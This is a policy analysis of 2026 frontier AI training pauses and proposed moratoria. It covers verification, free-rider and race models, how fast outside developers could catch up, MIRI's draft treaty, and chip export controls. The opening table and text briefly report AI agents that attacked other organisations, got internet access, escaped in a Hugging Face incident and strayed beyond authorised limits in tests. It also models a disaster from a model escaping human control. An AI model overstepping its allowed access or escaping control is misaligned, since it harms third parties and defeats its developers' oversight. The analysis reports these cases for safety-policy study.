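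Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research aimed at making later models more capable. Business Standard explains that the wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. The company can still use older models for the same research during the wait.

| 2026 | Developer | What stopped | What continued | Length | Trigger | Who could verify it |
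|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announced 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Smaller-scale training and tests | Two weeks | Hugging Face attack | OpenAI; no outside check of the pause announced |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI | Largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller-scale training and tests | Start date unknown | Hugging Face attack and signs that Astra was Critical | OpenAI; no outside check announced |
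| From 7 August | OpenAI | Astra work that fell short of new security rules | Astra work that met them | Varied by task | Signs that Astra was Critical | OpenAI; the White House knew of the planned delay |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | Security tests with AI agents | 11 days | A model got limited internet access | OpenAI; no outside check of the pause announced |
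| Reported 28 September | OpenAI | October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Unknown | No end date | Model strayed beyond its authorised limits in tests | The public could see that no release came, but not the tests |
| Summer | Anthropic | External cyber evaluations and riskier reinforcement learning | Presumably lower-risk training | Several weeks for the training | Followed breaches during tests | Anthropic; no outside check announced |
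| November to January | Anthropic | Pretraining of the next model | Smaller research projects | At least six weeks | Higher internal standards; no incident | Possibly evaluators inside the company |
| Announced 30 November | Anthropic | Using a new frontier model to improve its successors | Other uses of the model | 14 days per model | Concern about recursive self-improvement | Possibly evaluators inside the company |

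Outsiders could see very little of this for themselves. They would notice if a product did not appear, but they could not tell from that whether the company had stopped training or was running late. METR and Redwood studied the behaviour of OpenAI's agents in July, which is a different task from confirming that training had stopped. In a separate pilot review, they found weaknesses in the company's internal monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told METR and Redwood it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the fixes.

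Anthropic may now be somewhat easier to check because it has begun working with outside evaluators embedded in the company, though Mowshowitz doubts that they have the employee-like access Anthropic originally promised. To verify a pause in pretraining, the evaluators would need to see what the company's computing clusters were doing, including any in secure facilities. OpenAI's and Anthropic's cloud suppliers might notice a large drop in use, but a company could use the idle chips for other work.

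### How much the pauses cost

OpenAI said that its new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that monitoring alone took roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference (running of models) it monitored. It also said that the September pause had hurt it competitively. Amodei claims that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. These are the companies' own accounts, and none includes a figure for lost revenue or competitive position.

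According to Amodei's figures in Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, leading American developers are often only a few months apart, and Chinese models generally trail American ones by six to 12 months. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, a complete six-week stop would use up about half of its lead, and an 11-day pause about an eighth. The real losses were probably smaller, since other research continued and some of the security work would have been necessary anyway.

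When progress is faster, a developer gives up more capability for each week it pauses. Business Standard reported that METR found Anthropic's systems were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. A developer that paused for six weeks in late 2026 might therefore give up as much capability as it would have in a three-month pause in 2025.

### Evidence for restraint, or only for short pauses

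An optimist can point out that competition evidently leaves room for some restraint. Around the time Anthropic dropped its pledge, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind were suggesting that no single company could slow down without help from regulators, according to Semafor. Nine months later, Anthropic delayed its next model without being forced to by a law, an agreement with competitors or an accident. OpenAI also held back a model that it could have sold.

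The delays also came after Anthropic had withdrawn its promise. This suggests that the company's willingness to stop did not depend on the promise, and that a developer without one might also pause if its managers saw a serious enough danger. But competitors and governments cannot rely on that willingness, because a company that has made no promise can change its mind without breaking its word.

The more sceptical reading is that the companies paused only for as long as they could without losing their lead. On Amodei's figures, no training stop in the table lasted long enough for a Chinese developer trailing by the usual gap to overtake. Most of the stops also served the company's own interests. OpenAI's agents had attacked other organisations, and continuing as before would have risked lawsuits, new regulation and the theft or sabotage of its own systems. Even a company with no concern for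 its competitors' behaviour or for the public might have stopped for two weeks.

Anthropic will wait 14 days on its own, but Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days at first. If he considers the longer period necessary for safety, the difference is a sign of how much competition limits what Anthropic will do alone. The shorter period could also reflect caution about an untested measure, since Anthropic calls its version experimental.

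For a pause as long as a moratorium, the evidence better supports the sceptical reading. The 2026 cases show that a developer can stop while others continue. But in none of them did a developer keep its training on hold while a competitor passed it, which a long pause could require if an outsider kept training. In every training pause that has ended, the company itself decided that it was safe to resume.

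Both companies have asked for rules that would spare them this choice. In June 2026, Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI, while OpenAI argued that democratic governments should set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). By 30 November, OpenAI was calling for common industry standards so that companies that take longer to test their systems do not lose out to faster rivals. Developers confident that they could sustain long pauses alone would have less need to ask for such rules.

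A stronger test may come in January. Anthropic has said it will extend its delay if its safety work is not finished, but not what it would do if a competitor released a much better model first. Its current policy would allow it to start training in that case.

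## How much can one developer outside a moratorium undo?

If every leading developer but one stopped training, the damage the holdout could do would depend on how AI causes harm. If the risk grows with the number of developers, one outsider adds only its own share, and most of the moratorium's benefit remains. But if a single sufficiently capable model could cause a disaster, an outsider able to build it could make the moratorium pointless. The outsider would still need roughly four months to two years to catch up, based on recent estimates of how far followers trail.

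### When each developer that stops lowers the risk a little

Accidents during training are a plausible example. Ten developers running powerful agents would probably have more escapes like the one that hit Hugging Face than three would, so each developer that stops makes the others slightly safer. But the developer that stops bears all the losses from stopping, while a free rider gets the extra safety and keeps training.

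Economists have studied the same problem in pollution treaties. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Scott Barrett (1994) modelled agreements that no outside authority can enforce, so a country stays in only while membership serves its interests. He concluded that such agreements achieve little when many countries share the resource.

A small example with invented numbers shows why. Ten developers are deciding whether to stop. Each one that stops gives all ten, itself included, a benefit of 1, but loses 3.5 by stopping. A developer that stops on its own is 2.5 worse off overall, so without an agreement nobody stops. Members of an agreement do whatever is best for them as a group. In a group of three, each member that stops brings the group a benefit of 3, which is less than the 3.5 it loses, so the members don't stop. In a group of four, the benefit is 4, which is more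 than the loss, so all four stop.

A coalition of four is therefore stable. Each member gets 4 − 3.5 = 0.5. If one leaves, the other three resume training and the one that left gets nothing, so it is better off staying. A fifth developer has no reason to join, because it gets 4 outside and only 5 − 3.5 = 1.5 inside.

If all ten developers stopped, each would get 6.5, for a total of 65. The coalition of four produces a total of 26, of which the six outsiders get 24. Reducing what developers give up by stopping does not help. If each gives up 1.5, two developers are enough to make stopping worthwhile, so the stable coalition shrinks to two and produces only 17 out of a possible 85.

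One holdout does limited damage here. If nine developers stopped, each would get 5.5, compared with 6.5 if the holdout stopped too. But the holdout would get 9, so every developer would prefer to be the holdout.

Osmani and Tol point out that models of this kind cannot explain real treaties with high membership, such as the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. They conclude that the standard assumptions need changing.

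### When one developer is enough to cause the harm

Suppose instead that the disaster comes from the first model to escape human control, whoever builds it. Each developer still loses 3.5 by stopping, but now each gets a benefit of 10 if all ten stop, for a net gain of 6.5, and no benefit if even one continues. If one outsider is able to build the model, the nine that stopped each lose 3.5 and would do better to resume training.

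No developer gains by free riding in this case. A developer that trains while the other nine stop gives up 6.5 and gets nothing. It might train anyway because it thinks its model is safe, or because it expects another developer to break the agreement.

That second reason is a serious obstacle. If a developer thinks each of the other nine will stop with probability p, independently of the rest, its expected payoff from stopping is 10p⁹ − 3.5, which is positive only when p is above about 89%. If only one other developer had to stop, p would only need to be above 35%. This type of agreement is much easier to reach when few developers can cause the harm.

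A developer may also be able to cause a disaster without being certain to cause one. Suppose ten developers could train past the limit, and each one that does has a 10% chance of losing control of its model. If those chances are independent, the risk of at least one disaster is about 65% when all ten train and 10% when only one does, so the other nine greatly reduce the risk by stopping. But if 10% is the chance that all such models are uncontrollable, whoever builds them, the risk is 10% in both cases and the nine can only delay a disaster by stopping.

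Amodei leans towards the view that each developer poses a separate risk. In the second part of his essay, he rejects the idea that AI has a fixed chance of causing disaster, because so much depends on how developers build it. If he is right, how carefully the outsider works matters as well as its capabilities. A moratorium that stopped nine careful developers but not a careless tenth could leave most of the danger in place.

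### The race model

An outsider can also change the behavior of developers that are still training AI. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise succeeds.

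µ determines how much capability matters. When µ is high, teams differ so widely in capability that cutting corners seldom changes who wins. The last variable is enmity, e. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, so at e = 0 it does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Two teams that know nothing about either side's capability choose the same safety level, s, so each wins half the time. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But it adds ε to the risk of disaster in the half of cases that it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/2. The gain and the loss balance at s = µ/(2e), so both teams choose that level, or complete safety if that figure is above 1. With e and µ both at 1, each team chooses a safety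 level of 0.5, and the race has a 50% chance of ending in disaster.

The race in this example becomes more dangerous when the teams know more. A team that knows only its own capability takes less care if that capability is low. If every team's capability is public, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows. Its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. When e is 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead runs a 70% risk of disaster. The table shows the risk calculated from the paper's formulas when e is 1 and µ is 2.

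| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Lower enmity reduces the three risks, which fall to 0%, 19% and 23% with two teams and e = 0.5. Extra teams usually raise the risk, but they can lower it when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. At µ = 10 and e = 1, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

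The finding about information is a problem for a moratorium because inspectors who check whether developers have stopped may also reveal how far along each one is. A leader that learns a rival is close behind might take more risks if the agreement collapsed. But the model does not include inspectors or the option of stopping, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest that trust and agreements could take teams out of the race to the bottom.

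The result depends on several assumptions. Precautions must slow a team down, since otherwise every team would take them. The first team to finish must win the whole prize, and every team must judge the danger correctly. At e = 1, each team must also consider losing to a rival as bad as a catastrophe, which is an extreme view for a company that would lose only market share.

Taken literally, the model implies that a lone outsider has no reason to take risks, because all its rivals have stopped and it can proceed as slowly as it likes. A real outsider might still take risks if it stayed out because it did not believe in the danger, or if it feared that the members would resume training.

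### How long the outsider needs to draw level

If the members stop completely, an outsider that trails them by L months and continues at a fraction r of its former pace catches up after L/r months. The lag L is how long ago the leaders had a model as good as the outsider's best one today. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes this lag from the catch-up time because forecasting the catch-up time requires further assumptions about computing power, talent and how much AI speeds up research.

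Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The table uses Amodei's range of six to 12 months for Chinese models, as given in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

| Lag when the members stop | Time to draw level at full pace | At half pace |
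|---|---|---|
| 4 months (open-weight models) | 4 months | 8 months |
| 6 months (low end for Chinese models) | 6 months | 12 months |
| 12 months (high end for Chinese models) | 12 months | 24 months |

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have lagged American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. It dates models by public release, but American developers often use their best models internally for months before releasing them. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the lag to account for this.

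The figure for open-weight models may also be too low. *How far behind are open models* (2026) suggests that public benchmarks understate the lag of open models by almost a factor of two, which would make the four-month lag nearly eight months. In November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Tom's Hardware) reported that Chinese developers' lag could grow to as much as nine months as they lost access to rented chips and the output of American models.

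Which developer stays out can matter more than any of these corrections. Leading American developers are seldom more than a few months apart, so if Google refused to join a private pause, the lag could be close to zero. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was delaying training of its next model.

Members keep their lead longer if they slow down than if they halt. Suppose they lead by L months and continue at a fraction p of their old pace, while the outsider works at r times that old pace. The gap closes at a rate of r − p, so the outsider catches up after L/(r − p) months. If the lead is six months, the members work at half pace and the outsider at full pace, that takes 12 months, compared with six under a halt. If the outsider also slows to half pace, it never catches up.

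Amodei argued in September that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, because Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that she asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. She found that the implicit answer was "the larger, the better". A government that thinks this way would never consider its lead large enough to slow down.

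### Why the outsider might slow down or speed up

A developer outside the moratorium could slow down when the leaders stop, if it relies on their work. ChinaTalk compares Chinese developers to a cyclist riding in another's slipstream. These developers can copy methods that American developers have already shown to work, buy training data months later at a lower price, and train on the answers of American models (distillation).

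ChinaTalk cites an estimate by IFP, an American think tank, of how much distillation helps Chinese developers. The top American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which alone should give them a lead of roughly 13 months. Distillation cuts that lead by about half, to six and a half months. If this help ended on the day the members stopped, and Chinese computing power kept growing as before, a Chinese developer would need about 13 months to catch up, which corresponds to an r of one half.

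But the help would continue after training stopped. The members' existing models would still be for sale, and an outsider could keep learning from them until its own models were as good. To reduce r while the outsider caught up, members would also have to restrict access to their models.

Anthropic and OpenAI have already begun to do this. In September Anthropic reported that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. Anthropic says its new defences have cut data harvesting by 90–99%, possibly at a cost of 5–7% of its revenue. It does not expect the effect to last, because the harvesters will look for ways around the defences. ChinaTalk adds that hiding a model's reasoning works poorly for programming, where users still see the code the model writes and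 the actions it takes.

Copying the leading developers helps an outsider least once it has caught up with them. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines three ways developers with little computing power could keep up: inventing better methods, replicating the leaders' methods and learning from the leaders' models. Only inventing better methods could take them past the frontier, and they have no obvious advantage in doing so, because most of a developer's computing power goes on experiments and the leaders can run more of them.

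According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, ByteDance founder Zhang Yiming banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models, reportedly because distillation could help it catch up with the leaders but it would struggle to surpass them. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likewise doubts that China would push the frontier much further if American developers stopped.

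A moratorium with a limit above today's best models has a second margin of safety, because an outsider that catches up with the members has nobody left to copy. Suppose the outsider is six months behind the members, and the limit is another six months of progress ahead of them. If the outsider catches up at full pace and then slows to half pace, it takes six months to draw level and 12 more to reach the limit, or 18 months in total.

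The outsider could also speed up, because members that stopped training would need fewer chips and their cloud suppliers would look for other customers. If a 16-fold advantage in computing power is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth a little over three months. An outsider four months behind could make up most of that lag by doubling its computing power, although putting the extra chips to use would take time.

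Staff might also move, since researchers who wanted to keep building frontier models would have fewer places to work. Investors would have fewer developers to back. Epoch AI notes that researchers move in both directions between rich and poor developers, and that the richest probably have the best talent. A moratorium would weaken one reason for researchers to stay with the richest developers.

Chips and people move more easily within a country than across a border with export controls, so an American developer outside a private pause is the most likely to exceed its old pace. At twice that pace (r = 2), it would close a four-month lag in two months. A Chinese developer facing tighter limits on chips and models is more likely to slow down. For that developer, the 12 to 24 months in the half-pace column is a reasonable guess, but too uncertain to base a treaty on.

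### How an agreement can deal with holdouts

A treaty can be written to take effect only once a minimum number of parties have joined. In the free-rider example, a clause requiring all ten developers to join would make joining the better choice for each, because joining would bring 6.5, while refusing would mean no agreement and a payoff of 0. But developers may not believe the others would stick to the clause. If nine joined and one refused, the nine would still gain 5.5 each by going ahead, so the holdout could expect them to drop the requirement.

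The same clause is more credible when a single outsider can cause the harm, because the nine would each lose 3.5 by going ahead without it. Nobody has to stop until every necessary party has agreed. But this gives each necessary party a veto, and it might demand money or exemptions in return for joining.

Counting members would be a crude way to decide when an AI treaty takes effect. To take effect, the Paris climate agreement needed 55 parties that together produced at least 55% of global emissions, and an AI treaty could set a similar threshold for computing power. The United States had about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing power and China 14%, according to an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis cited by the law and policy site Just Security. The United States and others could therefore meet an 80% threshold without China. Only a threshold above 86% would require China to join.

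Developers or states can also each promise to stop if a named list of others makes the same promise, with all the promises taking effect together. This removes the risk of being the only one to stop. It fails if the conditions are incompatible, for example if the United States and China each wait for the other to stop first. The parties also need a way to check whether the others have stopped. Most company policies that refer to rivals instead release a developer from its promise when a rival behaves badly.

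Conditional restraint has some support among developers. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that more than 1,200 employees, including Amodei, signed the July 2026 statement on competitive pressure. They asked the US government to help develop the tools for a coordinated slowdown but did not promise to use them. One signatory from Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good.

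Penalties for staying out directly discourage free riding. William Nordhaus proposed this for climate policy in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Club members would cut their emissions and charge a tariff on imports from non-members. In the example of ten developers, a developer that joins an established coalition loses 2.5 more than it gains from its own restraint. A penalty above 2.5 would make joining the better choice regardless of how many others had joined.

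Members must be willing to impose the penalty, though, and tariffs also cost the countries that charge them. Penalties would be less reliable against a developer that expects to win a race, since it might accept a large loss of sales for the chance to build the most powerful technology first. Losing access to chips would be harder for it to accept, because that would slow its training as well as cost it money.

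### Which outsiders matter

A moratorium can work without developers that cannot reach its limit. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* similarly suggests that governments hold climate negotiations with only the twenty or so largest emitters. For AI, the equivalent group is the developers with enough computing power and skill to train a model above the limit.

The number of developers that could defeat a moratorium by staying outside it depends on where negotiators set the compute limit. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals that would begin regulating models at between 10^21 and 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that recent models from DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot took between 4 × 10^24 and 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Any of these three companies could therefore defeat a moratorium with a limit of 10^24 FLOP by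 staying outside it. None of those models reached 10^25 FLOP, but Alibaba's Qwen3-Max may have, according to an estimate that Epoch AI calls speculative.

A higher limit would leave fewer outsiders to worry about but permit more dangerous models. Past training runs are only a rough guide to what a developer could do next, especially if it rented more chips or concentrated its computing power on a single run.

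A developer needs skill as well as computing power to build a leading model. Epoch AI notes that the best models are not always the ones trained with the most computing power, and that xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size. Skill can also make up for some missing chips. Epoch AI thinks distillation may let a developer match broad frontier abilities with several times less computing power, but doubts that it can close a tenfold gap.

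On present evidence, Moonshot could significantly weaken a moratorium by staying outside it, and so could any of the large American developers. Safe Superintelligence has the skill, but whether it could do the same depends on how much computing power it can get from Google or elsewhere. A small start-up without a large cluster could do little to weaken a moratorium in the moratorium's first year, even if it refused every pledge. That could change if the moratorium lasted, because better algorithms would keep reducing the computing power needed to build a dangerous model.

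## What can member states do about a developer in a country that stays out?

Member states can deny an outside developer chips, money and customers, and in the extreme they could attack its data centres. Cutting off chips would probably stop a developer in a small country that has to import them. It would slow but not stop a Chinese developer, and would have little effect on an American one for years.

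The most detailed plan for dealing with outside states comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that believes superintelligent AI built with present methods would probably cause human extinction. Its paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen draft articles for a coalition led by the United States and China. No government has adopted the draft.

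### The limits in MIRI's draft

The draft prohibits any training run above 10^24 FLOP, the same threshold at which Miotti's treaty would start to apply. It also prohibits more than 10^23 FLOP of post-training (further training of an existing model). Runs above 10^22 FLOP need approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, who check that the developer uses only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs need no permission. A technical body can make exceptions for work such as medical AI and self-driving cars.

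Any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a monitored facility. A cluster of 16 would take about two years to perform 10^24 FLOP.

The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms would otherwise undermine these limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. The restrictions cover research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across unmonitored sites, chip manufacturing and more efficient AI chips. The technical body would decide which of this research to monitor and which to prohibit.

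### What members could do to outsiders under the draft

Article I allows only members to own and operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence. It also requires each member to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures against the development of superintelligence in non-member states. MIRI's *Summary* explains that members do not have to enforce the ban on outsiders themselves. If Brazil joined, it could leave sanctions on a neighbour to the United States and China, but it could not obstruct those sanctions.

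Article VI sets a presumption of denial for sales of AI chips and chip-making equipment to outside states. Members would also need authorisation to sell outsiders any chip made with a 28-nanometre or finer process, including the processors in recent phones and laptops.

Under Article VIII, members may not fund, host, teach or equip prohibited research, which would stop an American university from running a laboratory for an outside developer. Article X encourages but does not require members to look for dangerous AI work in outside states. It also offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

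Under Article XII, members would normally start with trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these failed, a member could take "Protective Actions", which include sabotage by hacking, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. The member would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and the conditions under which it would stop.

A state could not avoid these measures by joining and then leaving. Article XV requires a departing member to give 12 months' notice and to hand over or disable its large chip clusters, and the state can still be attacked afterwards.

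To use force, a member needs credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence or is about to try. Article II makes this condition easier to meet by presuming that aim whenever a developer exceeds the limits without permission. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so a run of that size in an outside state would meet the condition even if the developer only wanted a better chatbot. Force would still have to be necessary, proportionate and a last resort.

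The draft's Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would review each attack. It would act only by consensus, so either country could apparently block a finding that its own attack had broken the rules.

### How export controls reach a developer

A developer such as Moonshot needs thousands of AI chips to train a frontier model, and very few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces around 90% of the most advanced processors, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron dominate the market for the high-bandwidth memory that the chips need.

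Members could cut off an outside developer's supplies at several points in the chip supply chain. If Nvidia refused to sell to the developer, it might hire engineers to design its own chip, but it would still need a factory to make the chip. Scher (2026) adds in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that chip designers rely on software from a few companies, including Synopsys and Cadence, which could also refuse to serve the developer.

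US export controls already apply to some of the foreign companies in this chain. Under the foreign direct product rule, they cover certain goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. TSMC uses American machines, so it needs a US licence to make an advanced AI chip for a Chinese customer, even if the customer designed the chip and no part of it enters the United States. The United States applied an earlier version of the rule to the Chinese company Huawei in 2020, and TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders.

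A treaty could make these controls harder to evade, because the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan would enforce them under their own laws instead of in response to American pressure. Taiwan would need a special arrangement, since China and most other countries do not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could declare itself bound by the treaty and admit inspectors, as it already does under the nuclear non-proliferation regime.

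In a post about states that stay out, MIRI argues that it would be "virtually impossible" for an outsider to produce the best AI hardware if China, the United States and their close allies all joined. That is reasonable if the outsider is the United Arab Emirates or Brazil, but not if it is China, which already makes some AI chips.

### How well the controls on China have worked

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Chinese developers have far less computing power than American ones, probably partly because of these controls. But Epoch AI's estimates for recent DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot models are four to six times MIRI's proposed limit, so the controls have not kept these developers below it.

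Some chips reach China illegally. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought in between 100,000 and one million H100s. Even with the lower number, a developer that had all the chips in one place could pass 10^24 FLOP in about three hours. Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) reports that the United States suspects Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

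Chinese developers can also rent chips abroad. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, projects that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. Singh also reports an unconfirmed social media post by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claiming that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group built their latest models with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Nvidia is not allowed to sell to China.

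Other chips reach China with the US government's approval. According to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, the head of the US export-control bureau pressed his staff to speed up approval of sales of the H200, a more powerful relative of the H100. A moratorium would have the same weakness if members granted licences whenever their own companies wanted the sales.

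*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes a November 2026 Commerce Department rule aimed at data centres that rent computing power to customers from countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that will give such customers more than a set amount of computing power, which *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) puts at roughly 750 H100s. The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and lets the US government consider penalties for countries that tolerate evasion.

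The rule took effect on 19 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026), so it is too early to judge the results. But its threshold is much too high for a moratorium like MIRI's. On Scher and colleagues' assumptions about chip efficiency, 750 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 16 days. The same chips could train a model the size of recent ones from DeepSeek, Zhipu or Moonshot in two to three months.

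### Money, customers and rented chips

Financial sanctions work through the companies that deal with a developer. The US Treasury can freeze the developer's American assets and forbid Americans to do business with it. It can also threaten to cut foreign banks off from the dollar if they handle the developer's payments. This would badly hurt a start-up that raises money in New York and buys servers in dollars. But Moonshot could still take yuan from Chinese investors such as Alibaba and Tencent and spend it on Chinese suppliers.

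The United States has already tried milder measures. A Treasury rule that took effect in January 2025 barred Americans from investing in Chinese developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. That same month, the Commerce Department put the Chinese developer Zhipu on its Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to the companies on it. Zhipu has continued to release new models.

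Members could also close their markets to the developer. MIRI suggests banning imports of AI services from outside states, partly to protect companies that obey the moratorium from cheaper competitors that do not. A ban on paid services would cost the developer revenue. It would be hard to enforce against open-weight models, though, because users can download them once and run them on their own machines. According to Singh, Chinese developers already worry that the US government will restrict their open-weight models.

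Whether to cut off cloud services is a harder choice. Scher and colleagues would initially let outsiders rent chips in member states, where inspectors could check that nobody was using them for a prohibited training run. They add that members could end this access if necessary. A complete ban would reduce the outsider's computing power at once but give it more reason to build data centres that members cannot inspect.

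These economic measures are much easier to justify legally than force. States generally have no duty to trade with one another unless they have agreed to, and World Trade Organization rules include an exception for essential security interests. But an outside state could dispute whether the exception applies and retaliate with its own sanctions.

### What members could detect from outside

A large data centre is difficult to hide. One H100 uses about as much electricity as an average American home, so 100,000 of them use as much as a small city. Satellites can detect the buildings, the transmission lines and the waste heat. Smaller clusters leave fewer signs, as Scher and colleagues' estimates in the table show.

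| Cluster size, in H100s | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Satellite and aerial surveillance | Monitoring electricity use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 3 hours | Very useful | Very useful |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Very useful | Very useful |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Somewhat useful | Little use |
| 100 | 117 days | Little use | Little use |
| 16 | 2 years | Little use | Little use |

A cluster of 1,000 chips is therefore the most awkward case, because it could exceed the limit in under two weeks and satellites might miss it. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find clusters of about 10,000 chips, are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. These are expert judgements that nobody has tested against a government trying to hide its chips.

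*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says that tracking chips from the factory would be more reliable than searching for hidden data centres. If members knew where every new chip went, they would notice when a shipment disappeared. Tracking would not help with chips that China made in its own factories, or with those smuggled in before tracking began.

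Scher and Thiergart also found that most of the verification methods they studied need years of further research. In many cases, physical inspections could replace the missing technology, but an outside state has not agreed to inspections and would presumably refuse them.

Research is harder to detect than training. Scher's 2026 paper lists 28 ways of checking a ban on AI research, but 17 of them concern organisations or chips declared to inspectors, and most of those 17 need the organisation's cooperation. For secret projects, he has most confidence in whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work. Members could offer whistleblowers rewards as well as asylum, much as the US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects.

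He also cites a finding that researchers developed about half of the algorithmic innovations behind the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100s provide. He calls clusters of that size "effectively undetectable". In an earlier talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), Scher described checking compliance with the research ban as one of the weak points in MIRI's plan.

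Members would probably notice an outside state building a very large data centre and could respond before it opened. They would have much less warning of a new training method that made such a data centre unnecessary.

### How an outside developer could work around the controls

An outside developer would keep the chips it already had. AI chips are usually useful for only a few years, so the stock would shrink if members stopped all new supplies. But the developer could do a lot of training in that time. By the estimate in the last section, a leading Chinese developer could catch up with the members in one or two years, even at half its usual pace.

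The developer could also split a training run among several smaller sites. Developers prefer to train in a few large data centres because the chips have to exchange a lot of data. Scher and Thiergart warn that if better methods reduced that need, several sites of around 5,000 chips each could carry out a large run together. Members would then have to find and watch many more buildings.

Open-weight models give an outsider another head start, because members cannot recall models that people have already downloaded. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and published the weights of many of them. An outsider could improve one of these models instead of training a new one. Sixteen H100s would take about ten weeks to reach the draft's post-training limit at the efficiency Scher and colleagues assume, and a cluster of that size would not be monitored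 even in a member state.

Algorithmic progress would make every other problem worse. If the computing power needed for a given capability kept falling by a factor of three each year, then in four years 16 chips could do in nine days what would take them two years today. A moratorium would slow this progress by ending most of the research that produces it. But the outsider's own researchers would keep working, and one major invention could save years. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed by a factor of seven.

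### Researchers who move

Frontier AI depends on a small number of people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. MIRI warns that even a few of those people could make a disproportionate difference if they moved to a developer outside the moratorium.

MIRI proposes making it illegal for people from member states to carry out prohibited research anywhere in the world, so that anyone who did would risk arrest. The United States adopted a similar rule for chips in October 2022, when it barred Americans from supporting advanced chip production in China without a licence. Many American engineers working there stopped.

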